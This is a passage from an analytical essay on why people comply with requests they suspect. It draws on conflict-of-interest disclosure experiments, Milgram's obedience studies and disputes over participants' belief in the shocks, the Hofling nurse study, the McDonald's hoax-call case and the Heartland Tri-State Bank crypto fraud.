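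The experiments do separate insinuation anxiety from the panhandler effect. In the second experiment, participants were less keen to help the doctor when the doctor disclosed a conflict of interest than when the doctor did not, but their insinuation anxiety was higher. This was true whether the disclosure seemed voluntary or required by law. Anxiety averaged 2.54 when a receptionist handed over the information on a sheet of paper and 2.73 when the doctor disclosed it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, anxiety averaged 1.71 when the doctor mentioned having nothing to gain, which was lower than when the doctor said nothing on the subject.

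The fourth experiment involved real money and 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man working for the researchers offered each passenger $5 for filling in a short survey. They could take the $5 or instead enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. The lottery was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would get a small bonus if they chose it. To test whether the extra conversation explained the increase, he told another group that the lottery carried some risk before recommending it, and 17% chose it.

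Passengers who heard about the bonus trusted him less, giving him an average of 4.75 out of 7, against 5.19 in the other two groups that received advice. So people complied more while trusting less, as in Pittsburgh. It is much less clear that insinuation anxiety was the cause. It rose only from 2.59 to 2.89 out of 7, which was not quite significant, and the average passenger evidently felt little of it. The increase in compliance also came from the women, 47% of whom chose the lottery after hearing about the bonus, against 15% after plain advice. For men, the figures were 29% after hearing about the bonus and 32% after plain advice. The researchers had not predicted this difference. Among women, the wish to help the man rose along with the anxiety, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Taking the advice cost only 28 cents on average, so it was an inexpensive way to avoid an awkward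 moment.

Insinuation anxiety nevertheless seems closer to what happens in fraud. Fraudsters rarely admit that they stand to gain and then ask for sympathy. They pose as bank staff, officials or lovers, and an honest person in any of these roles would be hurt by suspicion. Kevin's girlfriend claimed to be hurt when he asked whether she was genuine. In an essay for Time, Sah extends the idea from advice to requests of any kind, where refusing may seem to signal distrust or disrespect. But the advisers in all these experiments had a real conflict of interest and disclosed it truthfully. No experiment of this kind has shown that people hand money to a suspected impostor for fear of offending an honest person.

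### How hard people find it to refuse

Research on ordinary requests suggests that refusing is more uncomfortable than most people expect. Flynn and Lake, in *If you need help, just ask* (2008), found that people asking for help underestimated by as much as half how likely others were to agree. Those asking tend to overlook how awkward it is to say no. Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, has continued this work with colleagues. By 2016, participants in at least 12 such studies had made requests of more than 14,000 strangers, and they consistently expected more refusals than they got.

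In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that an experimenter could search them while the owner waited in another room. In the first of two studies, 100 of 103 people did so. Criminal Legal News' *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches* reports 90% compliance in the second study. Among other participants, who only imagined the request, 86% in one study and 88% in the other thought that a reasonable person would refuse.

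People may expect a reasonable person to act differently from themselves, so later experiments asked them to predict their own behaviour. In Sommers and Bohns (2024), *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, 27% of those who imagined the search said they would permit it, but 92% of those who faced the request complied. The gap also appeared with handbags and backpacks, and it persisted in a more representative sample in which participants could earn money for accurate predictions. This should make people cautious about saying they would have hung up on Cowles's callers.

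In the second phone study, Sommers and Bohns also tested a common proposal for reforming police searches by having the experimenter tell some participants that they were free to refuse. This information made no significant difference to how many complied or how free they felt to say no. The researchers concluded that people comply for social reasons rather than because they do not know their rights. Savani, in *Why Policy Design Must Account for the Psychology of Compliance*, discusses Sah's similar argument that whistleblower protections are not enough if they permit dissent but leave the social penalty for it unchanged.

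However, the phone studies did not measure suspicion. Participants may have handed over their phones because a university researcher seemed trustworthy or an experimenter's request carries some authority. High compliance with an odd request does not by itself show that people acted against their better judgement.

Comparing the same request made in person and by email shows most clearly how hard it is to separate trust from pressure. In Roghanizad and Bohns's *Ask in Person* (2016), students asked strangers to fill in a questionnaire, and an average of 7.15 out of 10 agreed face to face, compared with 0.21 out of 10 by email. Some of the emails probably went unread, but in a second experiment, which asked people to correct a document for no pay, even those who answered the email were much less likely to agree than those who met the student. They felt somewhat less uncomfortable about refusing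 and trusted the student considerably less (4.37 on average, against 5.66). Meeting someone in person therefore seems both to lower suspicion and to make it more uncomfortable to refuse. The notes in the lottery experiments are especially useful for separating these effects because they changed compliance while trust stayed level.

### Replications and later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the lottery or ferry experiments. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, records that in 2019 Sah successfully replicated an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore. The replication confirmed that disclosure leads advisers to give more biased advice, but neither study found much effect on the people receiving the advice. In another experiment on financial advice, disclosure hurt the adviser but not the client. Disclosure therefore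 does not reliably increase compliance.

When compliance does rise, distrust may not be the cause. Sah and other colleagues studied surgeons who told men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. In recorded consultations at four American hospitals, 71% of the men who heard this later had surgery, against 26% of those who did not. The difference was much smaller in a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Of those who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, against 65% of those who did not. The men who heard it also trusted the surgeon's expertise more. Someone looking only at their choices might have mistaken this for the effect in Pittsburgh.

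Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced trust even in honest advisers who had given good advice. A client who can refuse such an adviser without embarrassment may mistakenly reject good advice and be worse off.

The largest practical test of outside disclosure took place at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, with just over 1,900 patients. Before their appointments, some patients were sent a letter from the hospital disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Of those sent this letter, 57% later knew about the ties. As a group, they trusted their doctors as much as patients sent an ordinary appointment letter did, and they missed or cancelled no more appointments. Because the disclosure had not made patients suspicious, the trial could not show whether learning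 of a conflict privately and in advance helps suspicious patients refuse advice.

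## Doubt in Milgram's obedience experiments

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which ran at Yale University from August 1961 to May 1962, giving in to pressure apparently meant hurting someone else with electric shocks, rather than losing a few dollars as in the lottery experiments. Many participants objected aloud but carried on. Psychologists often cite the experiments as proof that people will do what they believe is wrong when an authority figure tells them to. But some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, which gave them much less reason to stop.

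### Up to 450 volts

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first official version, with 40 men who had volunteered for a study of memory. A rigged draw made each participant the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. A sample shock of 45 volts helped convince him that the machine worked. Whenever the learner answered a question wrongly, the teacher had to give him a shock 15 volts stronger than the last.

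The learner actually received no shocks. He answered by pressing buttons until the teacher reached 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no further sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four "prods", beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused could leave and keep his $4.50 fee.

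Fourteen men stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 (65%) went on to 450. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that, on average, 1.2% would go that far. An observer saw one businessman push his fist into his forehead and mutter, "Oh God, let's stop it," but the man obeyed to the end.

Milgram then made the learner's suffering more obvious in a second baseline. The learner mentioned a mild heart condition beforehand, complained about his heart at 150 volts and later screamed (Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*). Again, 65% of participants continued to the end of the shock scale. Milgram then varied this procedure about 20 times. The table combines figures from Russell and from Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*.

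| Version | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher cannot see or hear the learner (pilot) | Nearly 100% |
| Teacher hears the learner protest from the next room (second baseline) | 65% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Shabby office in another town, with no visible link to Yale | 48% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 21% |
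| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 15% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 3% |

Most of these groups had about 40 members, and the one with friends and relatives had 20, so small differences between their results mean little. Some of the changes simply made it easier to refuse. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several participants assured him they were raising the voltage while secretly giving weaker shocks. They evidently thought the shocks might hurt, and found it easier to lie to him than to refuse.

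### Doubting the order and doubting the shocks

Doubting that it was right to continue gave a participant a reason to refuse. "This isn't right," said one man as he stopped. "It's a hell of an experiment." But a participant who doubted that the shocks were real had a reason to carry on, since a fake shock would hurt nobody.

A teacher who doubted the experimenter's story had less reason to stop, because the shocks might be fake, but doubt gives a fraud victim more reason to refuse. Once Cowles doubted that Michael worked for the CIA, she had reason to think she would lose any money she gave him. A sceptic who went to 450 volts is therefore a poor model for a victim who pays a suspected fraudster. That sceptic is more like someone who answers a prize letter because they see no harm in replying.

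People could also doubt the danger without realizing that the shocks were fake. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants would have sensed, if only vaguely, that Yale would not put the learner at serious risk. A participant could believe the shocks were painful and still trust the experimenter, who said they caused no permanent damage. One obedient participant said afterwards that he had assumed the researchers would not make trouble for themselves by injuring anyone.

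The variations cannot easily separate these doubts, because Milgram often changed the teacher's view of the learner and the pressure to obey at the same time. In an early pilot, participants could see the learner through a screen, and Milgram noticed that some looked away as they gave the shock. He replaced the screen with a solid wall. Russell argues that measures like this kept people obedient partly by making the harm more ambiguous, which would mean that doubt about the shocks contributed to obedience.

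### What participants said they had believed

Milgram wrote in 1963 that no participant had suspected the shock machine was a fake. Participants expressed more doubt in a questionnaire he sent after all the experiments had ended, with a report explaining the deception. He published their answers in his reply to Orne and Holland and again in his book.

| Belief about the learner | Refused at some point | Obeyed to the end | All |
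| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully believed he was getting painful shocks | 62.5% | 47.9% | 56.1% |
| Had doubts, but thought he probably was | 22.6% | 25.9% | 24.0% |
| Was not sure | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Had doubts, and thought he probably was not | 7.6% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Was certain he was not | 1.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

Milgram added the first two rows and concluded that 80.1% of participants had believed the shocks were real. But the same answers suggest that scepticism was more common among those who obeyed. Of those who obeyed to the end, 20% had thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake, compared with about 9% of those who refused.

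Gina Perry, a historian of science, later found in Milgram's archive an unpublished analysis by his assistant Taketo Murata of whether belief in the shocks affected obedience. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, report that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped at a lower average voltage than those who did not. If belief made no difference, at least 18 of the 23 versions would show this pattern by chance only about once in 190 times. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the team had 656 questionnaires, 56% of them from people who had refused at some point, and found that believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse.

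That last figure is probably an odds ratio, and the difference in percentages is smaller. Combining the 56% with Milgram's table suggests that about 62% of full believers refused, compared with about 48% of everyone else and 36% of those who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake. Disbelief accounts for only some of the obedience, since roughly 38% of the people who said they had fully believed in the shocks still went to 450 volts.

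Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalysed Milgram's data and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Perry's. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. In Milgram's table, 74% of obedient participants and 85% of disobedient participants thought the shocks were at least probably real. Whether those figures are very similar is partly a matter of judgement, and Perry's comparison within each version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the gap is due to chance. But the table does support the article's main point, that most people who obeyed did not think the shocks were fake.

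Participants' distress is weaker evidence than it seems that they believed the learner was suffering. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, 40 people gave shocks to a learner they knew was computer-generated. They still tried to help by stressing the right answer as they read out the options. People can evidently feel for a victim they know does not exist, so Milgram's participants in 1961 may have doubted that the shocks were real even as they sweated and stuttered.

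### Disbelief as an excuse

Everyone who filled in the questionnaire already knew that the shocks were fake. Men who had gone to 450 volts could make themselves look better by saying they had guessed this, and men who had refused could make their refusal look nobler by saying they had been completely convinced. Both motives would produce the pattern that Perry and colleagues found, even if belief had not affected whether the men obeyed. But participants also had some reason not to admit suspicion, since doing so meant telling a researcher that the experiment had failed.

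The pain ratings in Milgram's first article avoid some of this problem. Right after the session, participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale, where 14 meant extremely painful. But the interviewer asked how painful the shocks had been to the learner, which presupposed that the learner had felt them.

*What we say and what we do*, a later study, gives some idea of how often people use disbelief as an excuse. Participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. The researchers expected anyone who had kept the money because they thought the shocks were fake to say so, to avoid seeming immoral. Participants who had believed the shocks were real would have had the same motive to claim disbelief. Yet the researchers found no significant link between belief and the amount of money kept. This counts a little against the idea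 that excuses produced the whole pattern in Milgram's data, although participants in the later study chose privately, with no experimenter insisting.

Sincere doubt may not have been much of an excuse either. Russell, building on earlier work with Robert Gregory, argues that sceptics could not be sure because the wall hid the learner, so anyone who continued was risking the learner's safety. The threshold rule supports this. Ignoring any benefit from helping the research, continuing makes sense only when p, the probability that the shocks do serious harm, is below s/L. If hurting the learner is 100 times as bad as the discomfort of refusing, the threshold is 1%, and a teacher who is 90% sure that the experiment is a hoax should stop. Only 3.8% of the obedient participants said they had been certain it was a hoax.

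One participant reasoned this way in the version with friends and relatives. "I don't believe this!" he told the experimenter. The experimenter asked why, in that case, he did not just finish, and the participant answered, "I can't take that chance." He voiced his suspicion during the session, so it cannot have been hindsight.

Still, Russell's argument is about what a sceptic ought to have done. People often treat a probable conclusion as settled, especially when it lets them avoid an unpleasant argument. Some participants who fully believed the shocks were painful may also have put the chance of real injury below 1%, because they trusted Yale. The questionnaire asked about pain, not injury, so it can't show how many did.

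### Real shocks and a modern repeat

In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King removed the doubt about the shocks by using a real victim, a puppy. They told 26 students to give it increasingly strong shocks, and the students could see it react. The shocks were real, though mild enough to do no lasting harm. All 13 women and seven of the 13 men (77% of the group) went to the end, some of them weeping. The students could hardly have thought the animal was acting, so people can continue while believing they are causing pain. But many people would be more willing to hurt a puppy than a person, and the students could still trust the researchers not to let the puppy come to serious harm.

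Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication addressed a different doubt, about whether people would still behave as they did in 1961. For ethical reasons, he ended each session just after 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. He chose that point because few of Milgram's participants who went past it stopped later. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 82.5% of participants in Milgram's second baseline continued after the learner's cries at 150 volts. That is 33 of 40 people, and 26 of those 33 went on to 450 volts. In Burger's version, 70% were ready to continue.

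According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, participants in Burger's replication who first saw someone else refuse obeyed as often as those who did not. Burger screened out people likely to recognise the experiment, but his learner was also an actor, so the replication cannot show how many of those who continued had realised he was acting.

### Four accounts of a doubtful teacher

Milgram proposed that people in a hierarchy can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and hand over responsibility to that person. A teacher in this state could still think the order was wrong but not feel that it was up to him to act on that belief. If so, obedient participants should have paid little attention to the learner, but many were visibly distressed on his behalf, and the participants in virtual reality tried to help him.

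Responsibility may still matter. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, told participants to send real, mildly painful shocks to another person. Refusal was associated with how participants rated responsibility. However, the analysis was exploratory, and refusing an order may itself make people feel more responsible.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project, an explanation they call engaged followership. On this view, a participant with doubts carries on as long as the research seems worth the unpleasantness, and stops when he comes to side with the learner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* summarises a study in which they and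 a colleague asked 32 social psychologists and 96 students to judge how far each version of the experiment encouraged identification with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions judged to encourage identification with the experimenter. But the raters were outsiders reading descriptions, and nobody had asked Milgram's participants which man they identified with.

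Haslam and Reicher also point to the fourth prod, the only one that is clearly an order. If participants had obeyed blindly, it should have worked best. For *Shock Treatment*, their group put 14 professional actors, each playing a character they had developed in advance, through versions of the experiment without telling them what would happen. Almost everyone who heard the fourth prod refused to go on. The same thing happened in Burger's replication. These results count against any theory of automatic obedience, but the experimenter used the fourth prod only after the first three had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most reluctant. Many of them might have stopped whatever he said next.

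More direct tests have given mixed results. *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) describes studies in which the perceived status of a scientific field affected people's willingness to obey. Le and Caspar, by contrast, found no difference in how often participants refused between those who identified more with the experimenter and those who identified less. Their shocks were only mildly painful, so participants may have felt less conflict than Milgram's did. But their decisions to obey or refuse did not depend on guessing whether an actor was pretending.

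Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) studied 91 recorded conversations with participants in the minutes after the session. Most of those who had obeyed justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed. Others said that they had been following instructions, or that they had agreed to take part and felt bound by it. Relatively few mentioned the importance of the research, although engaged followership predicts that they would. Hollander and Turowetz concluded that participants had treated the situation as normal and trusted the experimenter to keep it safe.

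On their account, a teacher resolves his doubt by deciding that the experimenter must know what he is doing, much as the woman on the fake vehicle-registration site told herself that it belonged to the government. Haslam and Reicher replied that trusting the experimenter in this way is a sign of engagement with him. That may be true, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart. The conversations took place before participants had months to reinterpret their behavior in hindsight, but obedient participants needed an excuse as much then as later.

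A simpler explanation is that people follow a social norm against openly defying someone in authority, because breaking it would make others think badly of them. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists this among rival theories. The teacher may be sure that the order is wrong but continue because refusing would cause a scene. If this explanation is right, he would spare the learner when he could do so without a confrontation. The participants who lied over the telephone did this, which is hard to explain if they had handed over responsibility or committed themselves to the research. They were a minority in one version of the experiment, so the norm may not explain why the others obeyed.

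### What the recordings add

Later studies of the tapes show that the experimenter's pressure on participants varied more than Milgram's account of four fixed prods suggests. David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University who studied 140 sessions, writes in Medical Xpress (2021) that the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire or bully anyone, and that participants tended to leave at once when he did offer arguments. But Perry found a much harsher session in a later version with female participants, in which the experimenter insisted 26 times that one woman continue. A single obedience rate can therefore combine people who went along quietly with people who gave up arguing.

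In 2026 Kaposi and David Sumeghy published an analysis of 136 recordings from versions close to the baseline. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, explains that they checked whether teachers completed five steps for each shock: reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the switch and reading out the correct answer. No obedient participant completed all five steps every time. On average, obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused, before they did so.

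The gap exists partly because violations became much more common as the learner's protests grew, and participants who refused to continue missed some or all of the worst part of the session. But the most common violation among obedient participants was reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, so that he could not have heard it. Someone committed to the research would have waited, because a learner who cannot hear the question cannot show whether punishment helps him learn.

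Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's failure to correct such mistakes trapped participants in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied. But a teacher who had decided the screams were fake would have had no reason to pause for them, and a frightened one might have hurried to finish the session. Listeners cannot tell the two apart from the tapes, because Milgram never had the experimenter stop at 200 or 300 volts to ask how sure the teacher was that the shocks were real.

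## Doubtful orders at work in a hospital, a restaurant and a bank

Milgram's participants had no rulebook, and in most versions of the experiment the only person they could consult was the experimenter. Employees usually have written rules and colleagues to ask, but some still carry out orders that those rules forbid. Staff did so in a hospital study in the 1960s, during a series of hoax calls to American restaurants, and at a Kansas bank that failed in 2023. Most of the staff who complied left little sign of having doubted their orders, so it is unclear whether all three cases show people suppressing doubts in front of authority.

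### An overdose ordered by telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a man telephone 22 nurses on night duty and order an overdose. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the script. The caller, a stranger to all the nurses, gave his name as Dr Smith and said he worked in psychiatry. He had each nurse check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he told her to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

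The nurses had several reasons to refuse. Hospital rules barred them from giving medication on a telephoned order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, the dose was twice the limit on the box, and they could not tell whether the caller was a doctor. Even so, 21 of the 22 went to give the drug. A hidden observer stopped them before the patient received anything, and the pills contained only sugar.

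The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high, so it can hardly have made them suspicious. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor would not order an unsafe dose. Only one of the 22 had asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

So roughly ten nurses saw the clearest sign of danger and went ahead. They said they explained it away at once, much as the woman on the fake vehicle-registration site did when it asked for her bank details. That account may be too favorable, because nurses who had just learned that the call was a test might rather say they trusted the doctor than admit they had doubts and kept quiet.

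The nurses also knew the rule about telephoned orders. They told the interviewers that doctors often gave them anyway and became seriously annoyed with nurses who refused. When real doctors often break the rule, a telephoned order is only weak evidence of an impostor. Suppose that an impostor would always telephone, and that real doctors telephone 80% of their urgent orders. A telephoned order then multiplies the odds that the caller is an impostor by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises a 1% probability to about 1.2%. If real doctors telephoned only 2% of their urgent orders, the same call would raise the probability from 1% to about 34%.

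Hofling and colleagues also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and all but two said they would refuse the order. Most were students and none had received the actual call, so the comparison cannot measure how badly nurses misjudge themselves. They also considered the order without a doctor waiting on the line. A colleague whom a nurse stops to ask is in roughly the same position.

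### A familiar drug and a chance to ask

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. The gap between the two results is too large for chance to explain, even though both studies were small. The 95% confidence intervals put the true compliance rate no lower than about 77% in Hofling's study and no higher than about 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

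Because three things changed at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision with others. The nurses' familiarity with the drug is at least as good an explanation, and Rank and Jacobson gave both. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten could suppose that Dr Smith had some reason for the dose, but a nurse who knew Valium knew what too much of it does. The doctor's familiar name should, if anything, have made the nurses more trusting.

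Hofling's nurses could in principle have asked for advice too. The researchers ended the trial if a nurse began to contact another professional, so the 21 who set off towards the patient had not consulted anyone first. There may have been nobody nearby, and asking would have delayed their response to an urgent request.

Asking colleagues seems to have helped a great deal, but a group of two or three can have that effect only if the colleagues judge the order differently from the nurse on the telephone. If every colleague had been as likely to object as the nurses who took Hofling's calls, or one in 22, a nurse who asked two others would have had only a 13% chance that at least one of the three objected. The group would have needed about 47 members to reach the 89% refusal rate of the later study. A colleague might judge the order differently because they hear about it second-hand, have no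 angry doctor to placate and may know the drug. Of the people who considered Hofling's order in that detached way, on paper, 94% said they would refuse.

Colleagues seem to help less when they all face the same superior. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study in which Delaloye and colleagues put 48 medical teams through a simulated emergency with a child. A senior doctor working for the researchers gave an incorrect order for a heart drug, and half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when members challenged one another poorly and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically, although either could result from something else about the team. In a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, 59 students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Nobody had ordered the students to do anything, but 21 never directly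 challenged him.

In all of these experiments, the researchers staged a situation and observed how people responded. In *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) instead sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about real orders from doctors that the nurses had felt might harm a patient. A nurse who carried out such an order fits the definition of suspicious compliance exactly. According to JoVE, the nurses who had refused reported a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who had complied. But this difference may have followed from the choice, because nurses who have carried out a dangerous order have good reason to decide afterwards that the doctor was responsible.

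### The hoax calls that ended in 2004

For ten years, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of American fast-food restaurants to search their employees. Judge Acree (2009), in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, a Kentucky Court of Appeals opinion, counted more than 30 successful calls to McDonald's restaurants alone. This count does not give a compliance rate, because the caller could hang up on a sceptical manager and try another restaurant.

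On 9 April 2004, Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, took one of these calls. The caller said he was investigating a theft, and Summers thought his description of the suspect fitted an 18-year-old employee. On his instructions, she told the young woman she could be searched in the office or arrested. Summers then strip-searched her and took away her clothes and phone. The employee objected throughout and asked to leave, but the managers kept her there for more than three hours.

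Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley, to sit with the employee. Bradley spoke to the caller, told Summers forcefully that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, who did not work at the restaurant. He followed the caller's orders and sexually assaulted the employee, and later went to prison for it. Summers then handed the phone to Tom Simms, a maintenance worker. After a while, Simms and several other employees concluded that the call was a fraud, and the call ended. Summers's supervisor arrived and called the police.

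Acree mentions no doubts on Summers's part and calls her an unwitting accomplice who left her fiancé in the office without questioning whether that was proper. Summers stood to gain from this description because she was suing McDonald's for failing to warn her. The jury accepted it and awarded her $1.1 million, which the appeal court reduced. As far as the record shows, Summers believed the caller, so suppressed doubt isn't needed to explain what she did.

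Bradley clearly thought something was wrong, but he may still have believed he was talking to a policeman, since a person can object to how an officer treats a suspect without doubting that the officer is real. He refused to take part but did nothing more, so his refusal did not help the employee. Simms had no warning of the hoax either. He apparently discussed the call with the others, but it is unclear from the opinion which of them first realized it was a hoax, or what made them realize it.

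The expert witnesses at the trial agreed that the hoaxes worked because of "a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority". But the same caller's influence over Bradley and Simms did not last long. Summers was in charge of the shift, so dealing with the police was part of her job. The caller had also begun by giving her a suspect and a description, as a real investigator might have. By the evening, recognising the hoax would have meant facing what she had done to an innocent teenager, and Simms had nothing like that to face. Perhaps this kept her from seeing the hoax, which would help to explain why Simms, who came to the call late, saw it more clearly.

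McDonald's could have warned her, because its legal department had documented the earlier hoaxes. The judges found evidence that head-office managers deliberately kept this information from restaurants to protect the company's image. McDonald's also trained its staff to cooperate with the police without mentioning that someone was impersonating officers. The jury decided that proper training or a warning would have prevented the harm. The judges' opinion is not a neutral account, since on some points they had to accept whatever evidence favoured the winning side, and McDonald's had argued the opposite throughout a four-week trial.

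A warning could still have worked by making the trick familiar. A manager who had read a memo about a caller posing as a policeman and telling restaurants to carry out searches could recognize the next such request, instead of finding it unusual but official, and would not need courage to doubt it.

### Heartland's ten wires

Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in the farming town of Elkhart, Kansas. In late 2022, fraudsters contacted him online and drew him into what looked like a profitable cryptocurrency investment, which kept requiring more money. He used his savings, then stole from his church and an investment club, and in May 2023 began taking money from the bank. The US Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) lists ten wire transfers between 30 May and 7 July, totalling $47.1 million. The bank had $13.7 million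 in capital, and the state closed it on 28 July.

The staff who processed these wires had plenty of reason to find them odd. Heartland lent mainly to farmers. In April 2022, a month for which regulators had a full list, only one of the bank's 16 outgoing wires was for more than $1 million. Hanes's wires ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, and the request forms named a cryptocurrency platform. The bank also had controls for such cases.

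| Control | What the staff did |
| --- | --- |
| Daily limit per sender of $5 million, which the board cut to $3 million on 24 June | Exceeded it for three of the first seven wires and all of the last three |
| More than one employee to complete a wire | Followed it |
| An officer to approve every wire, from 24 June | The chief financial officer and others approved them |
| Duty to assess and report suspicious transactions | Left no evidence of having assessed the wires, and filed the first report on 24 July |

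The inspector general's reviewers believe the staff would not have sent the wires if they had followed the bank's policies. The daily limit alone would have blocked only six of the ten. To stop the other four, someone would have had to treat them as suspicious.

A second signature gave little protection, because the people who approved the wires all worked for Hanes. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025), a feature in the trade magazine Bank Director, reports that the chief financial officer approved eight of them. As compliance officer, the same person was also responsible for reporting suspicious activity, which would have meant reporting their boss and their own approvals.

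What the staff thought is much harder to establish. The reviewers believe that Hanes's dominance at the bank and his standing in the town made employees reluctant to ask questions. They cite people at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, who said the employees may have been hesitant. One interviewee added that in similar cases most of the staff involved say they were following orders. These are regulators' descriptions of how such cases usually go, not testimony from Heartland's employees. The reviewers also think the staff knew too little about cryptocurrency scams to detect this one. That is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because employees who noticed nothing wrong would have had no questions to hold back.

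*The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that Hanes told his colleagues he was helping a client. It describes them as "bewildered", but a person can be bewildered by a powerful boss's business and still assume it is honest. The record establishes that Heartland's staff deferred to Hanes, but not whether they suspected him. The lack of such evidence doesn't rule out suspicion, because an employee who admitted to it would also have been admitting to a failure to report.

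The first clear sign of alarm came after the last wire transfer. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison* reports that a visibly stressed employee told Brian Mitchell, a customer and Hanes's neighbour, that Hanes had wired money out of the bank. Mitchell spoke to a director that night. On 21 July, the chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve.

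### The warning Hanes ignored

Mitchell already knew part of the story because Hanes had asked him on the morning of 5 July for a ten-day loan of $12 million, offering him $1 million in return. Hanes showed him an account on his phone that seemed to hold more than $40 million and said he needed the loan to release it. "You're in a scam, walk away," Mitchell told him. He said that if the money existed, Hanes should fly to Hong Kong, hire an interpreter and come home with a bank cheque. According to court filings reported by NBC Miami, Hanes had his staff wire $8 million to the fraudsters that same day and another $4.4 million two days later. About a quarter of the money therefore left the bank after Mitchell had told Hanes it was a scam.

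Hanes also knew something about cryptocurrency. He had once told a colleague that anyone who used it must have something to hide, and in a 2022 interview with Bank Director he named crypto awareness as a priority for his board. Yet he told the court that he had believed in the deal until January 2024, when he flew to Australia to recover the money and his supposed partners produced nothing. Hanes's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), which his lawyer wrote to seek a shorter sentence, also presents him as a victim and puts his own losses at more than $1.1 million. The trip to Australia is better evidence that he believed, because the bank had been gone for months by then and he would have had to spend a lot of money just to keep up a pretence.

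His beliefs may not have made much difference by July. He had already sent $34.7 million of the bank's money before Mitchell's warning. If the investment was a fraud, he faced ruin and probably prison whether or not he sent another $8 million. In the threshold rule, L was close to zero for him personally, though not for the bank's shareholders, and B was the chance of escaping altogether. Even someone nearly certain of the fraud would have had a selfish reason to continue, so the July wires don't indicate whether he believed the investment was real.

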